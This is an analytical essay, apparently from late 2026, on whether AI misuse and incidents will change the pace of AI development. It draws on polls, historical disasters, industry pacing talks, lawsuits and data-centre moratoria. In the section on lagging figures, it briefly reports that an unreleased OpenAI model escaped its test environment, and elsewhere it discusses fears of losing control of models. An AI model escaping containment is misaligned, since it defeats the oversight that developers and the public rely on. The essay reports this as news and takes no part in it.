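Americans are uneasy about AI, but the polls do not show that misuse is the main reason. In October 2026, AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* reported that 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) cites a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. People could give either answer because they worry about terrorists, rogue agents or lost jobs, or because they generally distrust technology companies.

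In August 2025, a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 77% of Americans worried about people using AI to cause political chaos, 71% about AI putting too many people out of work permanently, and 61% about the electricity it uses. Misuse ranked slightly ahead of jobs, but people could say they were worried about every issue, and their answers don't show which worry would change their vote.

The timing suggests that misuse was not the main reason Americans became more worried about AI. The Pew Research Center found that the share who were more concerned than excited about AI jumped from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, and it was still about 50% in 2025. ChatGPT came out just before the jump, and most of the misuse that made headlines came after it. People seem to have become worried when they saw what AI could do.

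Jobs and data centres also affect people who will never encounter a scammer. Neighbours of a data centre, a building that houses the computers AI runs on, may blame it for noise or higher electricity bills. They can also try to stop it at a council meeting, an option they don't have with deepfakes. Harm to children probably matters more in court than jobs or data centres do, because parents who have lost a child make powerful witnesses. Terrorism and hacking seem to matter most to security officials. Claude Mythos Preview's hacking abilities alarmed them in April, before any public disaster.

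A few people have turned to violence over AI. In April 2026 someone fired shots at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note opposing data centres. Days later a man threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Prosecutors said the man they charged had carried a document about the danger that AI poses to humanity. Nobody was hurt in either attack. Neither attack was itself a misuse of AI, and neither seems to have been a reaction to misuse by criminals or terrorists. The evidence suggests that the first attacker was angry about a data centre and the second was afraid of the technology itself, though two cases are too few to show a trend.

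## Do these reactions change the course of AI development?

Governments have responded to misuse with lawsuits, laws on fake nudes, and limits on who may use the strongest models. A company can comply with all of these without slowing AI development, whether measured by growth in capability, investment or deployment.

### Why misuse might not slow AI down

One reason to think misuse won't change the pace of AI development is that most victims are too scattered to lobby as a group. The families who campaigned against sexual deepfakes did win a law, but it required almost nothing of the companies that build frontier models.

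The people who gain from AI are much better organised. A slowdown would quickly cost AI companies, their investors and their suppliers very large sums. Anthropic raised $81 billion in its stock market debut on 19 November 2026, the largest on record, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

Competition makes it hard for even a worried company to slow down. If it spends six months making a model safer and its rivals don't, it loses customers and the dangerous capability arrives anyway. In a July 2026 statement, senior employees of several AI companies acknowledged the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", as Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. Governments think about other countries in much the same way. The White House does not want to lose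 its lead over China, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

Rules against misuse mostly restrict users. The law on fake nudes punishes the person who publishes them, and a vetting scheme limits which customers may use a model its developer has already trained. Such rules can reduce sales, but they don't limit how capable the next model may be.

This last step is the weakest. A government could forbid companies from training models beyond a certain level of hacking ability until they can protect those models from thieves. Fear of criminals would then directly affect the pace of AI development, but Congress has not passed such a law.

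### AI is still growing fast

The figures for 2026 fit the argument. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score, and the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, five points above GPT-6 Astra's previous record. A five-point gain would have taken about four months at the old rate, but this one took roughly two.

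Anthropic reported in a securities filing on 2 November that its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, twelve times as much as a year earlier. Revenue grew by about 47% from the previous quarter, down from about 144% the quarter before. Growth of 47% a quarter would still more than quadruple revenue in a year. The company also disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, equal to about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Google released four models in the seven weeks to 18 November.

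Incidents could still have had an effect. That effect should be measured against how fast AI would have grown without them, just as uplift is measured against what a criminal could have done without AI. Suppose the best score on Epoch AI's index would have risen by 20 points in a year, but caution after a series of hacks cut the rise to 16. The hacks would have removed a fifth of the year's progress, even though the score would still have risen faster than its old trend.

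Incidents can slow AI development by making companies more careful, but progress can still accelerate if AI speeds up research at the same time. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers thought help from AI was a large part of the reason.

The figures also lag, because a company trains a model well before releasing it. In August, OpenAI paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) compared that month to a motor race under a caution flag, though the companies had no formal agreement to slow down. The burst of releases in the autumn suggests that the lull delayed the industry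 by weeks rather than years. But any effect on models that OpenAI would have trained in August may not appear in the figures until 2027.

### Nuclear power, air travel and the internet

Nobody can observe how AI development would have gone in 2026 without that year's incidents, so the next best test is to look at what happened after earlier disasters. Expansion slowed after two well-known disasters and continued after two others.

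| Event | Whom people mainly blamed | Alternatives to the technology | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | The plant's operator and the regulator | Coal | Utilities cancelled many planned reactors, and American regulators approved no new ones until 2012 |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | The Soviet authorities and the reactor's design | Coal and gas | Italians voted against nuclear power the next year, and Italy closed its plants |
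| Morris worm, 1988 | The student who wrote it | None | The internet grew from about 60,000 computers to over a million in four years |
| Attacks of 11 September 2001 | Al-Qaeda | Few for long journeys | Passenger numbers fell, but passed their old level by about 2004 |

People attribute too much of the slowdown in nuclear construction to the accidents. Construction costs were already rising in the 1970s, and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than utilities had expected. Worldwide, construction starts on reactors peaked in 1976, three years before Three Mile Island. American utilities never finished any of the reactors they ordered in the five years before the accident. The accident hurt an industry that was already struggling. France, which had little oil or gas of its own and a state-owned utility, kept building after both accidents.

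In November 1988, a graduate student released the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine and jammed perhaps a tenth of the computers then on the internet. The government responded by funding an emergency team to coordinate repairs, and a court convicted the student. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, the United States took over airport screening and airlines strengthened cockpit doors. Congress rescued the airlines rather than restricting them. A law enacted within eleven days of the attacks gave them $5 billion in aid and up to $10 billion in loan guarantees.

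The cases clearly differ in who or what people blamed. Both nuclear disasters were accidents, so people blamed the industry or the technology. In the other two cases, they could blame a person or a group, and governments tried to keep such people out while everyone else carried on. Misuse of AI usually has a culprit too, so it will probably slow AI less than accidents do.

Nuclear power also had substitutes, and each reactor was a particular building that people could oppose. A utility needed a site, a licence and billions of dollars years before it sold any electricity, so regulators, neighbours and lenders all had a chance to stop it. Nobody had to approve each new computer that joined the internet. AI reaches users much as the internet does, but the data centres where companies train models are much more like power stations.

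The effect of a misuse scandal also depends on the industry's finances. Demand for AI is growing much faster than demand for electricity was in 1979, but the spending depends on investors who expect that growth to continue. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that Anthropic's debut had failed to calm investors in AI shares. A scandal would probably do the most damage if investors were already looking for a reason to sell.

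Four cases are too few to show which of these differences mattered most, especially as they tend to occur together.

### What an incident would have to be like

Campaigners who want to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than all humans, have tried to work out what kind of warning shot would lead to effective action. They think it would have to happen early enough for governments to respond, and be sudden and shocking enough for everyone to notice. It would also have to surprise people, because an event they had expected gives them no reason to change their minds. People would have to blame AI for the harm and turn against further development. And someone would need to have a workable policy ready.

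An epidemic would be shocking enough, but investigators could easily fail to establish that AI had helped cause it. Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from. Proving that a chatbot had helped create a virus would be even harder, particularly if the attacker had used an open-weight model or spread the work over several accounts. Governments would also want AI's help to develop a vaccine, so the epidemic might increase support for AI.

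An attack on a power grid or a water company would be easier to connect to AI, since hackers now use it so widely. People notice such attacks when they disrupt daily life. In 2021, criminals attacked the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the American Southeast. The company shut the pipeline down, and drivers queued for petrol. A more technically sophisticated attack in 2015 cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, but it drew little attention outside the security field.

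Even an attack that everyone noticed could lead to more spending on AI. In its 2025 account of the Chinese hacking campaign, Anthropic argued for continuing to develop such models because the same abilities are crucial for defence. If a hostile state were behind an attack, the public would probably be angrier with that state than with the developer.

The campaigners conclude that governments should act now, a position they already held. Their reasoning about misuse is still sound, and it supports the view that even a serious attack might not change the pace of AI development.

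International action is harder to get. A comparison of past cases found that crises tended to produce agreements when a trusted institution already existed, the cause was clear, the harm crossed borders, a solution was available and governments' interests were aligned. Fallout from Chernobyl reached much of Europe, and the International Atomic Energy Agency was ready to draft treaties. Governments agreed on two within five months of the accident. Three Mile Island led to no treaty because the harm stayed within one country. The 2011 Fukushima accident received the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a non-binding plan.

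The two treaties adopted after Chernobyl set up a system for requesting help and required governments to warn one another about accidents, but they did not limit how many reactors a country could build. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 went much further and restricted production of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. By then DuPont, which manufactured these chemicals, had developed profitable replacements and supported regulation. A treaty that limits frontier AI would have to restrict production even though companies and governments would have no similar replacement.

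### Can concern grow without a disaster?

Some people who worry about AI don't think the world needs a warning shot. They point out that concern has grown for years, and very quickly in 2026, without a catastrophe. Lost jobs could create political pressure too. They also think most politicians who seem not to care just haven't paid attention, and that limited incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, or public statements by experts, can change that.

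They also think oil spills and plane crashes are the wrong comparison, because politicians could wait for an oil spill without risking their own lives, whereas an AI disaster might kill everyone. Governments understood the power of nuclear weapons before anyone had exploded one, and after the Second World War the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted nuclear disarmament.

The nuclear example is weaker than it looks, because understanding a danger early can make a government more determined to develop the technology first. Governments that foresaw the power of the bomb raced to build it, and the two superpowers then accumulated tens of thousands of warheads because they could not agree on how to disarm. Critics of this view add that people change beliefs like these when something affects them emotionally, though a vivid fictional scenario might work as well as a real disaster.

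The events of 2026 still partly support the optimists. By September the heads of the leading American AI companies were calling for slower AI development, even though no AI disaster had killed large numbers of people.

### Access, liability and security

Misuse has already changed AI companies' business in other ways, and these are easy to mistake for a change of pace.

| What has changed | Example | Effect on the next model |
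|---|---|---|
| Access | OpenAI reserves Astra's strongest hacking abilities for vetted users | Little, beyond some lost sales |
| Liability | States are suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users | Small unless the damages are enormous |
| Security | Anthropic wants better protection for its model weights before it trains again | Part of the reason for a delay of at least six weeks |

A company can grow so fast that even a very large penalty soon becomes small relative to its revenue. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, which was more than its revenue for the quarter. A year later, it took in that much in about eight days. A fine would affect the pace of AI development only if it grew with the company or came with an order to change how the company trains its models.

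Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants both legal liability for AI companies and limits on the pace of AI development. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him arguing that obeying a new AI law should not protect a company from being sued, but that liability alone cannot ensure safety. Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry closely, agrees on both points. A company that goes bankrupt can't pay for a catastrophe, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent catastrophes.

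Among the reactions to misuse, better security comes closest to affecting the pace of AI development. Anyone who steals a model's weights can use the model without its safeguards, and improving security takes time. A company that refuses to train a stronger model until it can protect the weights is slowing down partly to prevent misuse.

### The companies discuss slowing down

The most direct sign that AI development might slow came from the companies building it. On 12 September 2026, soon after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about the danger to humanity, Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day.

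*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) lists misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism among the risks, but the first reason it gives for slowing down is how fast AI had been advancing since the summer. Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with almost the same access as employees. Anthropic committed to this, and Altman said OpenAI would follow. Amodei also wanted the companies to agree on safety standards and limits on how fast AI advances, with help from democratic governments.

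He expected agreement with rival states to be harder. He thought the easiest step would be a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Joint testing of models before release would be more difficult, and a limit on how fast AI develops its own successors would be harder still. The easiest agreement would therefore address misuse without slowing AI development.

Six days after the essay, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on behalf of customers nationwide. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports their argument that rivals who agree to improve their products more slowly are cheating their paying customers. Under American law, agreements to restrict competition are generally suspect, even if their purpose is admirable.

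The subscribers accept that each company may slow down by itself, and that companies may ask the government for regulation or an exemption. But a company that slows down alone risks falling behind its competitors, and President Trump has rejected the calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy". Amodei had foreseen the legal problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering some conversations about safety. Altman replied that the companies need not wait for one. To win the lawsuit, the subscribers must prove that the four companies made an agreement, and public statements made on the same day may not be enough.

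Developers have struggled to agree on details. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reported that in the autumn Altman took OpenAI's staff through three proposals that the industry had discussed. It predicted that OpenAI would find it hard to get every frontier developer to agree. On 8 December, Euronews' *Can OpenAI and Anthropic agree on when to slow down AI?* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were sharing data on how fast their models were improving but disagreed about when to slow down.

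Anthropic did slow down by itself. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had put off the first stage of training its next model from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as writing that no incident had prompted the delay and that its main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

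The six-week delay is small by other measures. Over the long run, Epoch AI's index has risen by about 1.6 points every six weeks, which is a third of Fable 5.2's lead over the previous record. Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Other news may have contributed, but investors evidently did not see the delay as a serious loss.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomed Amodei's essay but thought it fell far short. He believes making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower development, much longer than America's lead over China, so it would need an international deal. Amodei rejects a full pause as neither possible nor desirable, and OpenAI's position is similar. *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published the same day as Amodei's essay, proposes limits on how capable superintelligence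 becomes relative to people, but calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

These talks are therefore real evidence against the claim that AI's course will not change. But they are only weak evidence that misuse will change it, because the companies are mainly worried about losing control of their models and about AI that speeds up its own development. Criminals and terrorists are a secondary concern.

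### Data centres

Local opposition to data centres could affect the pace of AI development even without an agreement among the companies. On 14 July 2026 New York became the first state to impose a moratorium on large new data centres. The order temporarily stops projects that need more than 50 megawatts of electricity while officials study their effects on the grid, water and air, according to Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026). Dalban's *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* (2026) reports that a stricter bill was on its way to the governor in early December.

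New York is unusual among states, but *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reported that by August most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction. State legislatures have also become less welcoming. *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (Bernard, 2026) found that, among the data centre bills it reviewed, the share that dealt with creating or increasing incentives for developers fell from 32% in 2025 to 11% in the 2026 sessions.

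Opponents of data centres mostly object to their effects on the environment and on life nearby, although Bernard thinks a wider backlash against AI has strengthened the opposition. Misuse may add a little to this opposition, since a person who is angry about deepfakes can join a campaign about electricity bills, but it is hard to find a case where misuse was the main motive.

A local ban may also only move a project elsewhere. A company that can't build in New York can try Texas or another country, losing some time and money. If many places refused at once, companies would compete for the remaining sites and the delays would add up. Nuclear power met this kind of resistance, but its customers' demand wasn't growing so fast.

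### Proposals waiting for an incident

Some politicians now want the power to control the pace of AI development directly. On 18 November, California published a report commissioned by Governor Gavin Newsom. It called for the state to be able to cap AI's ability to improve itself and to order emergency shutdowns. Hashim and colleagues report that the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, plans to start working with the legislature on the recommendations in January. They also think two new bills in Congress have some chance of success.

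These proposals came from fears about loss of control, but an act of misuse could help them pass, much as the Hugging Face accident drew attention to existing bills. The forecaster Nate Silver predicted in November, with medium confidence, that one major AI disruption to a system such as banking or aviation would rapidly change which policies people consider acceptable. Voters might not care much whether the disruption was an accident or a crime.

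Timing could decide whether such a change affected the course of AI. The federal law on fake nudes came 19 months after the events that inspired it, while some people in the field think AI could begin training more powerful successors as soon as next summer. If hackers used AI to shut down a large bank in the spring, California legislators might already have a bill in front of them. If the same attack came a year later, companies might already have trained the models the bill was meant to stop.
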